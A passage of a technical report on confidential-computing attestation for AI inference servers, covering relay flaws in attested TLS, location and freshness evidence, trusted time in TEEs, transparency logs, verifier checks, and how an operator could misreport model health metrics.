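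The finding is limited because the attack requires a stolen key, and an attacker needs some other weakness to get one out of a TEE. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, an entry for the resulting vulnerability in the confidential computing system Cocos AI, rates it 7.5 out of 10 and lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected. A single theft can still have lasting effects. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an example. An early version of Meta's reports contained no value from the client, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have reused its report and keys indefinitely. A client nonce prevents this reuse, but it doesn't stop a live relay, because the attacker can forward the nonce.

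### How vendors and standards groups responded

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the finding and lists four affected implementations: its own, Meta's Private Processing, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, describe a redesign of Cocos AI that also binds the evidence to the TLS session. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two further advisories, each rated 9.1. One concerned a simpler fault in which Cocos AI's software could accept a report with an empty data field on AMD systems. Key binding fails completely if the Verifier does not check this field.

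In July, the consortium's developers archived their code and Edgeless Systems published an advisory. In September, Privasys, another vendor, switched to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable at that time.

Meta's October white paper describes an attestation report that covers the public key and a bundle containing the client's nonce. This is one of the seven combinations that failed. Meta also creates a new key pair for every connection request, so an attacker would have to steal or predict the key while that client was connecting. This makes the attack harder but doesn't bind the report to the connection's shared secret.

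*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a response from the confidential computing vendor Anjuna, attributes the flaw to one way of building the protocol, not to the hardware or to remote attestation itself. This fairly describes the relay, since the quote is genuine and the client is wrong only about who presented it.

The IETF's SEAT working group is developing a standard for attested connections. Its draft *SEAT Use Cases* (June 2026) calls for binding evidence to the specific connection in every use case and cites the Cocos AI vulnerability. It also recommends using attestation alongside ordinary server authentication. This guards against the related diversion attack, in which an attacker redirects a client to a compromised machine.

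An earlier IETF proposal called for attestation during the handshake, but its authors withdrew it in July. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* favours attestation after the handshake, when both sides have a shared secret that the evidence can cover. A competing draft keeps the quote made during the handshake and adds another afterwards. Sardar and colleagues reply that if the later step prevents relays, the earlier one adds only complexity.

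### Evidence of location and custody

A customer with a correctly bound connection still does not know where the machine is. This matters because someone with physical access to a server may be able to extract its hardware keys.

The simplest evidence that a machine is in a cloud provider's custody is the provider's signature. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, compares the large providers. Only Amazon can issue a Nitro attestation document, so a valid one shows that the enclave runs on Amazon's system. Microsoft certifies a key for each confidential virtual machine in Azure. When the post appeared, Google did not add such a signature to the TDX quotes of its ordinary confidential virtual machines. According to the post, anyone could therefore run Google's published firmware on a TDX machine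 in a basement and get a quote that looks the same. A provider's signature is useful only if the customer trusts the provider to guard its buildings and sign honestly.

Intel has proposed a similar statement for any owner of its hardware. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed file that links one PIID to a named owner. If the PIID in a quote matches, the Verifier adds the owner's name to its results. The owner or another party signs the file, and Intel does not vouch for it, so the customer has to decide whether to trust the signer. If Northgate signed the file for server-0417, the customer would be relying on Northgate's own word, but others could later hold the company to that specific statement.

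An endorsement identifies the server's owner but not its address, and it can go out of date. The format has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement, and Intel's generator makes each one valid for five years by default. If Northgate sold the server without resetting it, the old endorsement could still match the machine. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter validity periods, with renewal alongside Intel's security updates. The system is also at an early stage. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced a first version of the generator that extracts platform identifiers but does not yet produce signed endorsements.

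Registries can use outside witnesses. In Proof of Cloud, an alliance of TEE projects, people verify that a particular provider controls particular hardware. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, this manual verification was the only level in operation when the post appeared, and the planned public registry could not yet be searched. The method assumes that the witnesses are honest and that nobody moves the machine after they leave. Checking each processor by hand would also be slow for a large fleet.

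Two further levels of Proof of Cloud are only planned. One would link the TEE's quote to evidence from a TPM, so the check would not depend on the operator's signature. It would also attest the host hardware as well as the guest, but someone would still have to establish which data centre the TPM is in. The other would add continuous monitoring.

Meta registers its own machines by publishing the identities of authorised hosts in a log that Cloudflare maintains and researchers can inspect. To use an unlisted processor, an attacker would have to get it added to the log, where the entry would be visible. But Cloudflare records what Meta submits, so the log is not evidence that anyone outside Meta has seen the machines.

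### Measuring distance and hardware with timing

Timing can test a claimed location without the operator's signature. A signal in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, or 200,000 kilometres per second. If a reply takes ρ seconds to come back, the machine can be no further away than

r = ½ × ρ × 200,000 km/s

A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds means the machine is within 79 kilometres of the measuring point. Each measuring point gives a circle, and the machine has to be where the circles overlap. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested a rented B200 GPU this way. With 168 usable measuring points, they placed it within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. An earlier test, on a machine in Sofia, had far fewer points. Its smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres,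 and the test did not rule out Reykjavik.

An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that something is nearby, while a slow one does not show that the machine is far away. The test assumes that the measuring points are honest and are where their owners say. One of the original 169 points reported a physically impossible time, and Alpay and Alpay discarded it.

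A nearby proxy could also answer on behalf of a distant machine. Alpay and Alpay propose to prevent this by fingerprinting the GPU. Their program measures how long each of the GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. These times typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles on an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours, and their pattern distinguished that GPU perfectly from an RTX PRO 6000. But these are different products, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can tell two B200s apart, for which the paper relies on earlier research.

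The fingerprint does not fully solve the proxy problem either. The B200's location test timed a network connection, and one full sweep of the GPU's memory took about 2.5 seconds. A proxy could answer the network test while a GPU elsewhere supplied the fingerprint, and the extra travel time would be too small to notice in a measurement that long. Hashing the two results together in the certificate does not prove that they came from the same place. Without a hardware signature on the fingerprint, an operator who controls the host could also replay a recorded fingerprint.

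A TEE could close part of this gap by signing each measuring point's challenge with its attested key. A signature takes well under a millisecond, so forwarding the challenge to a distant TEE would add a noticeable delay. This approach would also depend on the key never having left the TEE, since a proxy with a copy could sign the challenges itself. Alpay and Alpay did not test it, because they designed their method for GPUs that offer no hardware attestation to the customer.

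## What ties the token to one moment?

Northgate Compute could save a good token from server-0417 and present it again next month, after the server has developed a fault. Its signature, quote and key binding would still be valid. In Sokolov's experiment, a nonce exposed a replayed quote. RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) describes three ways to show that evidence is fresh: nonces, synchronized clocks and epoch identifiers.

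### Nonces, clocks and epoch identifiers

A nonce is an unpredictable number that the customer sends for the workload to sign, and it requires no clock on the server. The workload could not have signed the number before the customer chose it, so the customer's own clock limits how old the signature can be. If the workload chose the nonce itself, it could have signed it much earlier. The IETF's *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026), a draft about certificate requests, describes nonces as a common method of showing freshness and requires the Relying Party or Verifier to supply them.

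With synchronized clocks, the workload signs a timestamp and the reader compares it with the current time. AIR accepts a receipt if

now − max_age ≤ timestamp ≤ now + clock_skew

If a customer accepts timestamps up to five minutes old, or up to 30 seconds ahead to allow for clocks that disagree, a token checked at 12:00:00 can carry any timestamp from 11:55:00 to 12:00:30. This check takes no extra messages, and many people can check the same token. But a compromised workload could sign a receipt at 11:00 and date it 12:00. Tsyrulnikov therefore says that a timestamp check without a nonce shows recentness, not freshness.

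Epoch identifiers work like a nonce that everyone shares. A distributor regularly sends a new identifier to servers and customers, and the workload includes the latest one in its token. Only the distributor needs a clock. If the identifier changes every ten minutes, a token with the current identifier is at most ten minutes old. If the customer also accepts the previous identifier to allow for slow delivery, the limit is twenty minutes.

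| Method | Who needs a reliable clock | What a valid token shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The party that sends it | The workload signed after that party sent the nonce | It gives other readers no evidence of the time |
| Timestamp | The workload and the reader | The time that the workload reported | The workload's clock or its report may be false |
| Epoch identifier | The distributor | The workload signed after the distributor issued the identifier | An attacker can delay new identifiers |

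Signed messages stop an attacker from forging epoch identifiers, but not from delaying them. If new identifiers reach a Verifier late, it may accept evidence that a server produced before being compromised.

A nonce's weakness matters most in an audit. Suppose a customer forwards the sample token to a regulator in March. The regulator can't tell from the random number whether the customer sent it in December or Northgate made it up the week before.

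A nonce also dates only the signature. The values in the token may be much older, because the workload can store a measurement and sign it later. To estimate the age of a measurement, Birkholz and colleagues add the time since the customer sent the nonce to the delay between measuring and signing. The sample token has a health measurement from 11:40:00 and a signature from 12:00:05. If the customer sent the nonce at 12:00:03 and checked the reply at 12:00:07, the drift figure is at most

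(12:00:07 − 12:00:03) + (12:00:05 − 11:40:00) = 20 minutes and 9 seconds old

The first difference comes from the customer's clock and the second from the workload's clock. The workload's clock can therefore show the wrong date without affecting the result, but it has to run at the right speed, and the workload has to report the times that the clock showed.

### Clocks inside a TEE

Many TEEs have no trustworthy clock of their own. Intel deprecated the trusted-time function for SGX enclaves in 2020. Newer enclaves can read the processor's timestamp counter, which rises at a fixed rate, but the host can change the counter whenever it interrupts the enclave.

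An enclave can ask a time server, but the host carries the messages. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *TriHaRd*, explain how a host can exploit the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which many computers use to set their clocks. The enclave sends a request at T₁, the time server receives it at T₂ and replies at T₃, and the reply arrives at T₄. The enclave then estimates its clock error as

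θ = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

If the enclave's clock is correct and each message takes 10 milliseconds, the four times are 0, 10, 10 and 20, and θ is 0. If the host delays the reply by another 100 milliseconds, T₄ becomes 120 and θ becomes −50. The enclave then calculates that its correct clock is 50 milliseconds fast. Signatures on the messages don't prevent this, because the host delays the reply without changing its contents.

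A host that delays messages can also change the speed of an enclave's clock. In Triad, a protocol that lets a group of enclaves keep time together, each enclave asks a time server to wait for a set period before replying, and counts how far its own timestamp counter rises in the meantime. Suppose the counter rises by 2.9 billion per second and the enclave requests waits of zero and one second. If the host delays only the immediate replies, by 0.1 seconds, the difference between the two counts falls from 2.9 to 2.61 billion. The enclave then treats a rise of 2.61 billion as one second, so its clock runs 11% fast.

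*An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) demonstrated this kind of attack with three enclaves. Triad's enclaves adopt the highest time they receive from one another, so one compromised machine can push the others' clocks arbitrarily far ahead. Even without an attack, the clocks typically drifted by about 110 parts per million, or 9.5 seconds a day. That drift hardly matters for an hourly health test, but a jump of several hours would.

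In TriHaRd, the proposed replacement, enclaves compare clocks but never adjust their own to match a peer's. An enclave stops issuing timestamps if its clock disagrees with the time server or with too many peers. The design assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the machines.

Confidential virtual machines such as the one on server-0417 are better protected. According to Bettinger and colleagues, TDX detects a hypervisor that shifts the guest's counter and reports an error when the guest resumes. AMD's equivalent for SEV-SNP, SecureTSC, keeps each guest's counter rising steadily. Tsyrulnikov warns that frequency scaling affects the counter on TDX, but Bettinger and colleagues say the counter runs independently of core speed on recent Intel hardware. Their description probably applies, because TDX exists only on recent processors.

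A steady counter measures elapsed time but does not give the date. The guest has to get the date from outside, usually over a network that the host controls. Nitro Enclaves use the host's clock directly. A TPM has a clock, but an attacker who owns the machine can set it to run up to 32.5% fast or slow, an error of almost 20 minutes per hour.

The workload writes the timestamp in a token, so even with a perfect clock, the reader has to trust the approved program to copy the clock's value correctly and attach it to the right event.

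### Four times in one token

Suppose server-0417 has the following history, with a cooling failure that makes one GPU miscalculate for 40 minutes.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | The guest starts and the processor measures it | Launch measurements in the quote |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | The workload loads Larkspur-70B and hashes its files | Model hash |
| Wednesday, 10:00 | The health test gives a drift of 0.012 | Health token A |
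| Wednesday, 10:10 | The GPU starts to miscalculate | None |
| Wednesday, 10:30 | A customer gets a wrong answer | Receipt for the answer |
| Wednesday, 10:50 | The GPU recovers | None |
| Wednesday, 11:00 | The health test gives a drift of 0.013 | Health token B |

Both health tokens are true, but neither reveals the fault. The customer's receipt can also be accurate in every field, even though it would link an answer from 10:30 to a health test from 10:00, a model hash from Tuesday and launch measurements from Monday. Someone who saw only the receipt's own time might conclude that the model was healthy at 10:30.

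If a fault starts at a random moment and a brief test always detects it while it lasts, the chance of catching it is its duration divided by the time between tests. Hourly tests would catch two-thirds of 40-minute faults and a tenth of six-minute ones. An operator who knows the schedule can lower that chance, for example by reducing traffic before each test to hide a fault that appears only under heavy load.

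MAI-1's commercial level allows this hourly schedule. The workload must still sign a receipt for every answer, so the wrong answer at 10:30 would come with a green status. Fields gives the whole token only one timestamp, so a reader can't tell whether the metrics are one minute or 59 minutes old. He also treats a receipt as void if it is dated outside its token's "validity window", but the published layout has no field for the window's end.

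The highest level, for regulated and insured systems, requires new measurements and a new token for every answer. This removes the hour-long gaps, but running the sample token's 500 test prompts for each answer would multiply the server's work by about 500. The workload would have to rely on statistics from ordinary traffic instead.

Some of those statistics react slowly. Fields defines entropy over a sliding window of requests and leaves the window's length open. Suppose another metric is the average of a score over the last 1,000 answers, with a normal score of 0.012, a faulty score of 0.100 and a limit of 0.050. At ten answers a minute, the 40-minute fault affects 400 answers. The average peaks at

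0.6 × 0.012 + 0.4 × 0.100 = 0.047

All 400 tokens would be green. A window of 100 answers would cross the limit after 44 faulty ones, in less than five minutes, but a shorter window makes false alarms more likely.

### Changes after the measurement

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state can always change right after the machine produces evidence. A Verifier can keep its evidence more recent by requesting it more often, but a new quote from server-0417 would still contain Monday's launch measurements.

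The workload could hash the weights again, but at the speed Duddu and He measured, this would take eight to nine minutes for a model with 70 billion parameters. Hashing the files again would also miss a change in the GPU's memory. Fields notes that two copies of the same model may differ in GPU memory because of padding and how software allocates space, so a hash of that memory may not match a fixed reference value.

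Another approach is to check what a program does while it runs. Control-flow attestation records the order in which a program moves between sections of its code and compares the record with a map of permitted moves. If section A may lead to B or C, and each of those leads to D, then A, B, D is a valid path and A, B, C is not.

This can expose an attack that leaves the code unchanged. A program often stores its return address, the location of the instruction it should go back to, beside its working data. If the program doesn't check the length of an input, an attacker can overwrite that address and make the program run its existing instructions in a harmful order. The hash of the code still matches. Researchers have demonstrated this attack on GPUs.

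*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz et al., 2026) extends control-flow attestation to programs that use a CPU and a GPU together. A GPU runs thousands of threads, so recording each one separately would produce an enormous amount of data. WarpGuard instead makes one record for each warp, a group of 32 threads that normally execute the same instruction at once.

It also records which GPU program the CPU starts, from where in its own code, and with how many threads. In the paper's example, a robot should run an obstacle detector, but an attacker substitutes another approved model that usually reports no obstacle. Both models are genuine and run correctly, so only the link to the CPU's code shows that the wrong one is running.

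The prototype detected a reproduction of the GPU attack. Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, report moderate overheads on eight inference workloads. They ran the prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and other devices, not on a data-centre GPU. They treat the operating system and the GPU driver as trusted. Both could be part of the measured guest in a confidential virtual machine, but they did not test that arrangement.

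WarpGuard would probably not have caught the fault on server-0417, because a neural network usually performs the same operations in the same order even if a weight or intermediate result is wrong. Control-flow attestation could therefore supplement a health test but not replace it.

### How long results stay valid

Verifiers and customers often reuse results to save time. According to Fields, NVIDIA's attestation tokens last 24 hours and Intel's collateral for TDX lasts 30 days. Collateral is the material used to check a quote, such as certificates, revocation lists and information about current security versions. Fields cites no vendor document for either figure, so a Verifier should use the expiry time supplied with each token or file.

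If Fields's figures are right, a GPU that passed at 09:00 on Wednesday could present the same result at 08:59 on Thursday, whatever had happened to it since. A combined token might then contain a new quote from the processor and a day-old result for the GPU.

The 30-day period applies to Intel's collateral, not to the quote. Suppose a Verifier downloads the collateral on 1 December and Intel announces a serious flaw the next day. If the Verifier keeps using its copy until it expires, it could accept vulnerable machines for another 29 days, even if every quote is seconds old. Birkholz and colleagues therefore count a result as fresh only if the Verifier also used the latest policy, endorsements and reference values. A customer can set a shorter limit on the collateral's age than the vendor does.

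### Checking the time afterwards

An auditor who checks the token months later needs evidence of its date from someone other than the operator. An independent timestamping service can provide this by signing a hash of the token together with the current time. A transparency log does this too, and keeps a public or auditable history.

Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, define a general design for such logs. The design, known as SCITT, became RFC 9943 in June 2026. Its authors had software supply chains in mind, but the log can accept any signed statement:

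1. The issuer signs a statement and submits it to the log's operator, called a transparency service.
2. The service checks the signature and its own published rules for registration.
3. It adds the statement to a log that nobody should be able to edit or reorder, and records the time.
4. It returns a signed receipt that proves the statement is in the log.

The proof can use a Merkle tree, like the one Sharif proposes for weights. The proof needs three hashes for a log with eight entries and about 20 for a log with a million. If the content is sensitive, an issuer can submit a hash of the statement instead of the statement itself.

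The registration time shows that the token existed by then, but the workload could have signed it much earlier. An epoch identifier in the token sets the earliest possible signing time. If an independent distributor published an unpredictable identifier at 11:59, and the log registered a token containing it at 12:01, the workload must have signed the token during those two minutes. The auditor needs a reliable record of when the distributor published the identifier, but doesn't need access to the workload's clock. Tsyrulnikov suggests combining AIR with similar markers, though AIR does not yet define how.

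These limits still apply to the signature, not the health test. The log also doesn't check whether a statement is true. If the workload reports a drift of 0.012 when the real figure is 0.200, the log will preserve the false figure and its arrival time.

MAI-1 uses SCITT to show that somebody registered the model, and renews that registration when the model changes. Fields requires operators to keep their health tokens, for at least seven years at the commercial level. But his public specification does not require them to log each token, so an auditor would have to get the tokens from the operator.

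### Tokens that never reach the log

Suppose Northgate tests server-0417 every hour for a day, gets 21 green results and three red ones, and submits only the green ones. The log then has 21 valid entries and no record of the red ones. A receipt can prove that a token is in the log, but the service cannot detect a token it never received. In the SCITT architecture, Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can submit some statements and withhold others.

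Numbering the tokens makes some omissions visible. If the red results were numbers 7, 8 and 9, the auditor would see the count jump from 6 to 10. The missing numbers don't reveal what the tokens contained, and the method has several other limits:

- If Northgate withholds the last three tokens, the auditor sees 1 to 21 with no gap.
- AIR's counter starts again when the workload restarts, so Northgate could restart it after a bad result and begin a new sequence.
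- Northgate could run two copies of the workload and submit only the better sequence.
- A compromised workload can sign any number it likes.

Tsyrulnikov lists several additions, including a manifest for each session and mandatory submission. A signed manifest of every token in a session would reveal a missing last token if the operator had to submit the manifest too.

Mandatory submission works best with a schedule. If a contract requires one token per server per hour, within five minutes of each test, the auditor expects 24 a day from each server and can treat each missing one as a red result. The deadline also prevents the operator from waiting for complaints before deciding what to submit. The auditor needs a complete list of servers, since an operator could otherwise leave out a faulty one.

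Customers can enforce the rule themselves by refusing any token without a receipt from a log they trust. Northgate could still hide a token it never showed to anyone, but not one it gave to a customer.

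## What does a verifier check, and how is that more than a self-report?

Suppose a customer passes Northgate Compute's sample token to an independent Verifier, along with the TDX quote, the eight GPU reports, the model's manifest and the nonce the customer sent. The Verifier can establish which program signed the token and what kind of machine that program ran on, but it can't measure the model's drift itself, so the accuracy of the reported 0.012 depends on the program that computed it.

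### Checking the token

For AIR receipts, Tsyrulnikov sets out four stages that have to run in order. The sample token can go through the same ones:

1. The Verifier checks the token's structure, including its size and signature algorithm. A failure usually means faulty or incompatible software, but it could also be an attempt to make the Verifier accept a weaker algorithm.
2. It checks the signature. A failure means that somebody changed the token after the workload signed it, or that a different key signed it.
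3. It reads the fields and confirms that each required one appears exactly once and has the right length. A failure again points to faulty software. For example, AIR rejects a model hash made up entirely of zeros, which a program might leave in a field it never filled in.
4. It compares the fields with what the customer expects. A wrong nonce or a repeated token_id suggests a replay. An old timestamp could come from a replay or a slow clock. A wrong model hash means that the workload reported a different model.

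The Verifier reads claims only after the signature passes, which keeps forged data away from the more complicated code in the third stage. AIR comes with 19 test receipts, including 17 that are deliberately invalid so that developers can confirm their software rejects each of those for the right reason.

Four of the invalid receipts test how strictly the software checks signatures. An Ed25519 signature includes a number S, and the equation that verifies it depends only on the remainder of S after division by a fixed prime, L. If L were 7 and an S of 3 satisfied the equation, 10 would too. Anyone could therefore add L to S and get a second valid signature without the private key. A program that identifies tokens by their exact bytes might then count one token as two, although the attacker couldn't alter the drift figure this way. To prevent this, AIR accepts only values of S below L.

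A token from a laptop could pass all four stages, because the Verifier gets the public key separately and nothing so far connects that key to server-0417. Tsyrulnikov requires software that checks AIR receipts to report whether it stopped at this point or also verified the hardware. If it stopped, nobody may present the result as evidence that the receipt came from a TEE.

### Checking the machine

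The next checks use the quote and the GPU reports.

| Check | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| The quote's hash equals quote_hash | Northgate supplied the wrong quote or altered it |
| The quote's signature and certificates lead to Intel | No genuine TDX processor signed the quote, or Intel has revoked a certificate |
| The quote covers the token's signing key | The key may exist outside the TEE |
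| The token's measurements equal the quote's | The workload misreported its measurements, or the token belongs with another quote |
| The quote's measurements equal the reference values | An unapproved program or version produced the token |
| The processor's firmware and the TDX module are up to date | An attacker may be able to break into the TEE through a published flaw |
| Debug mode is off | The host could have read the guest's memory, including the signing key |
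| The GPU reports match gpu_evidence_hash and NVIDIA's manifests | Northgate supplied the wrong reports, or a GPU has unapproved firmware |

AIR requires the first four checks to use a single quote. Cyntrisec's TDX version uses one quote from startup for the equivalent of quote_hash and another for the signing key, so Tsyrulnikov doesn't count its receipts as evidence of a TEE. If the quote covers a nonce, that nonce must also match any nonce in the receipt. Otherwise, a fresh receipt could arrive with an old quote.

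An altered workload can pass the fourth check. Northgate could build a version of the workload without the safety filter, and that version could report its own measurements accurately. These would match the measurements in the quote because the hardware measured the same altered program. To detect the change, a verifier would have to compare the measurements with reference values, including those for the registers that identify the workload.

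Tsyrulnikov describes an attack that shows why the Verifier needs several of these checks. An attacker breaks into the workload, copies its signing key, gets a fresh quote from a different program, and signs a token that contains the new quote's hash. The signature and quote_hash are both correct, but the new quote doesn't cover the stolen key. If the attacker makes the other program request a quote that does cover the key, that program's measurements won't match the reference values. But none of the checks would catch an attacker who signs with the stolen key and presents the original quote.

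Patch level and debug state can require judgement. Tsyrulnikov tells Verifiers to reject out-of-date machines unless the customer has explicitly accepted them for non-production use. Lundblade and colleagues define five debug levels in the EAT standard, from "enabled" to "disabled fully and permanently". "Disabled" means only that debugging is off now, so someone could have turned it on earlier, copied the signing key and turned it off again. The next level, "disabled since boot", rules this out for a key that the workload created after the machine started.

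### From checks to a verdict

A customer would rather receive a short verdict than a list of register values. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, propose a common vocabulary for it. The Verifier can rate eight aspects of a machine, such as its hardware, configuration and executables. Each rating is a number that belongs to one of four tiers:

| Tier | Standard values | Meaning | Possible case on server-0417 |
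|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | The Verifier reaches no conclusion | The Verifier doesn't understand the GPU reports |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The evidence supports trust in this aspect | The guest loaded only approved software |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | There is a known or possible problem | The processor is genuine but has a known vulnerability |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The Verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy | The guest's memory contains forbidden code |

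Verifiers can use the remaining negative numbers for reasons they define themselves. None of the eight aspects covers the quality of a model's answers, so a verdict on the model's health would need an extension.

*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) defines a signed message for these ratings, called EAR. Its overall status can't be better than the worst rating. In one example, the Verifier recognises the device and finds its hardware genuine, but also finds unauthorised code in memory, so the overall status is "contraindicated".

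A missing rating doesn't lower the overall status, so the status can still be positive when something has gone unchecked. In another example, which covers a machine with Arm's confidential-computing system, the part that runs the workload gets an overall "affirming" although the Verifier rated only its identity. Fossati and colleagues explain that the Verifier may not have the reference values for the workload, in which case the relying party has to finish the appraisal. A customer who read only the overall status of server-0417 could therefore accept a drift figure from a program that nobody had checked.

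EAR also separates the machine's claims from those the Verifier adds. The figure of 0.012 would go with the machine's claims. If the Verifier had compared that figure with a regulator's limit, it could add a claim that 0.012 is below the limit. The message can include the original evidence, which lets an auditor repeat the appraisal.

No tier is specific to stale tokens, so Sokolov adds the verdict "expired" for evidence that is too old or whose supporting certificates have lapsed. He translates "affirming" as "attested" and uses "contested" for a warning or contraindication where the evidence contradicts the reference values.

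These result formats are not yet RFCs. Lundblade and colleagues' EAT has been a Proposed Standard since April 2025, but EAR was still an Internet-Draft in early November 2026, held up by another document that it refers to. The May 2026 versions of EAR and of Voit and colleagues' vocabulary were both due to expire in late November.

Even a finished format wouldn't make different Verifiers' ratings equivalent. Voit and colleagues expect Verifiers to publish the types of checks they perform, but don't require a Verifier to prove how it reached a particular rating. The EAT standard also leaves the Verifier's rules to local policy. Two Verifiers could therefore give server-0417 different ratings on the same evidence, and a customer has to learn what each one checks.

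### Which fields are only the workload's word?

A valid signature from a bound key shows that the workload stated every field in the token. How far anyone else can check a field depends on what it contains. Tsyrulnikov sorts AIR's claims into three trust classes:

- A self-asserted claim has only the workload's signature behind it.
- An externally corroborable claim is one that a reader can compare with something they already have, such as a known hash or their own nonce.
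- An attestation-corroborable claim becomes reliable only after the Verifier has validated the quote and compared the claim with it.

Twelve of AIR's 18 claims are self-asserted. Eight of the sample token's 16 fields, not counting the signature, are self-asserted if the same definitions apply to its health and GPU fields.

| Field | Trust class | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| profile | Self-asserted | Check that it is a known profile |
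| issuer, model_name, machine_name | Self-asserted | Compare them with a list of expected names |
| token_id | Self-asserted | Reject a repeat |
| issued_at, health_measured_at | Self-asserted | Reject an implausible time |
| health_metric | Self-asserted | Nothing directly |
| nonce | Externally corroborable | Compare it with the number sent, if the reader sent it |
| model_hash | Externally corroborable | Compare it with the approved model's hash |
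| runtime_hash | Externally corroborable | Recompute it from the approved settings |
| health_test_hash | Externally corroborable | Recompute it from the approved prompts and baseline outputs |
| health_limit | Externally corroborable, if the reader has the limit from another source | Compare the two limits |
| quote_hash | Attestation-corroborable | Hash the quote |
| measurements | Attestation-corroborable | Compare them with the validated quote |
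| gpu_evidence_hash | Attestation-corroborable | Hash the GPU reports and validate them |

Some fields in the token are harder to corroborate externally than others. A customer who finds their own nonce in the token can tell that the workload received it. But if a Verifier finds the approved hash in model_hash, that shows only that the workload reported the expected value, since a program could copy the hash while loading another model. The hashes of the settings and the health test have the same weakness.

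The model hash and the drift figure therefore both depend on the program that reported them. Outsiders can know the correct model hash in advance, but nobody outside the server knows what the drift should be.

### Making the drift figure more than a self-report

Fields argues that computing the health metrics in trusted code inside a TEE prevents forgery. The TEE does stop Northgate's administrators from changing the metrics from outside the guest, but it doesn't protect against whoever wrote the program. Sokolov describes this problem with self-reports in general as "the witness is also the suspect". A health program whose only instruction sets the drift to 0.012 would run on genuine hardware, have the same measurement every time, and produce tokens with valid signatures.

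To rule out such a program, the quote first has to cover the code that computes the drift. Otherwise, Northgate could show reviewers a program that computes it correctly and run a different one. The quote also has to cover any script or settings file that the code loads later, since either could replace the calculation.

The measurement identifies the program but doesn't show what the program does, so an independent reviewer has to read the source code. The reviewer would spot the single instruction at once, but would find it harder to notice that a program skips the prompts on which the model does badly, or tests one copy of the model while customers use another.

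The reviewer also needs to know that the source they read produced the program on the server. Ordinary builds of the same source often differ because the tools record details such as the date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone with the same source and tools gets an identical file. The reviewer can then calculate the measurements the Verifier should expect. The reproducible build has to cover the whole guest image, because another program with enough privileges in the same guest could overwrite the drift figure before the workload signs it.

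If Northgate wants to keep its source code secret, it could show the code to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would build the image and give the expected measurements to the Verifier. Customers would then have to trust the auditor, since they couldn't repeat the build themselves.

A public program that reports its results accurately can still mislead if the operator chooses its inputs. Suppose Larkspur-70B has developed a fault that affects long programming tasks. Its drift is 0.002 on short questions and 0.090 on programming tasks, and the program reports the average over 500 prompts. If the limit is 0.050, the operator can keep the average below it by choosing mostly short questions.

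| Short questions | Programming tasks | Average drift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 50 | 0.011 | Within the limit |
| 250 | 250 | 0.046 | Within the limit |
| 200 | 300 | 0.055 | Over the limit |

All three results are accurate. An auditor can take this choice away from Northgate by selecting the prompts and baseline outputs and sending their hash to the Verifier. The measured program should reject any other test set and use the same weights and settings that serve customers.

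Metrics based on ordinary traffic are harder to protect. Northgate can send requests to its own server, and the workload may be unable to distinguish them from a customer's. If the model's answers varied too little, Northgate could raise the entropy above its floor by adding requests that produce varied answers.

If the program and its inputs meet all these conditions, a known program produced 0.012 on a known test. The Verifier still can't observe the drift directly, but Northgate can no longer simply choose the number.

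### Who sets the limit?

Fields argues that MAI-1 tokens prevent "self-grading" because they include both the measured values and their limits. Suppose the true drift on server-0417 rises to 0.080, but Northgate wants to report a green status. The result depends on where the Verifier gets the limit:

| What Northgate does | Verifier uses the token's limit | Verifier uses an auditor's limit of 0.050 |
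|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.080 and a limit of 0.050, but labels the result green | Rejects the token | Rejects the token |
| Reports 0.080 and raises the limit to 0.100 | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Reports a false drift of 0.012 | Accepts it | Accepts it |

Fields's rule catches the false label, which is an improvement on a colour-only token. It doesn't catch the raised limit, and catching the false drift requires the checks on code and inputs.

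The limit therefore has to reach the Verifier independently, as a reference value does. The EAT standard allows for this. In it, Lundblade and colleagues define reference values as values for any sort of comparison, not only exact matches, which includes "no greater than 0.050". Fields's table of related standards assigns his limits to CoRIM, a draft format for sending reference values to Verifiers, but he doesn't require the Verifier to compare the limits in the token with a separate copy.

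An auditor could sign a statement that contains the limit, the model hash and the test hash, and send it to the Verifier. The statement needs both hashes because a limit that suits one model or test may be useless for another. Alternatively, the developer could build the limit into the measured guest image, so that any change to the limit would alter the measurements. Reviewers would then approve the limit along with the code. In either case, the token can include a copy of the limit for readers' convenience, but that copy isn't authoritative. Adding the auditor's name to the token would not be enough, since the workload could write any name there.

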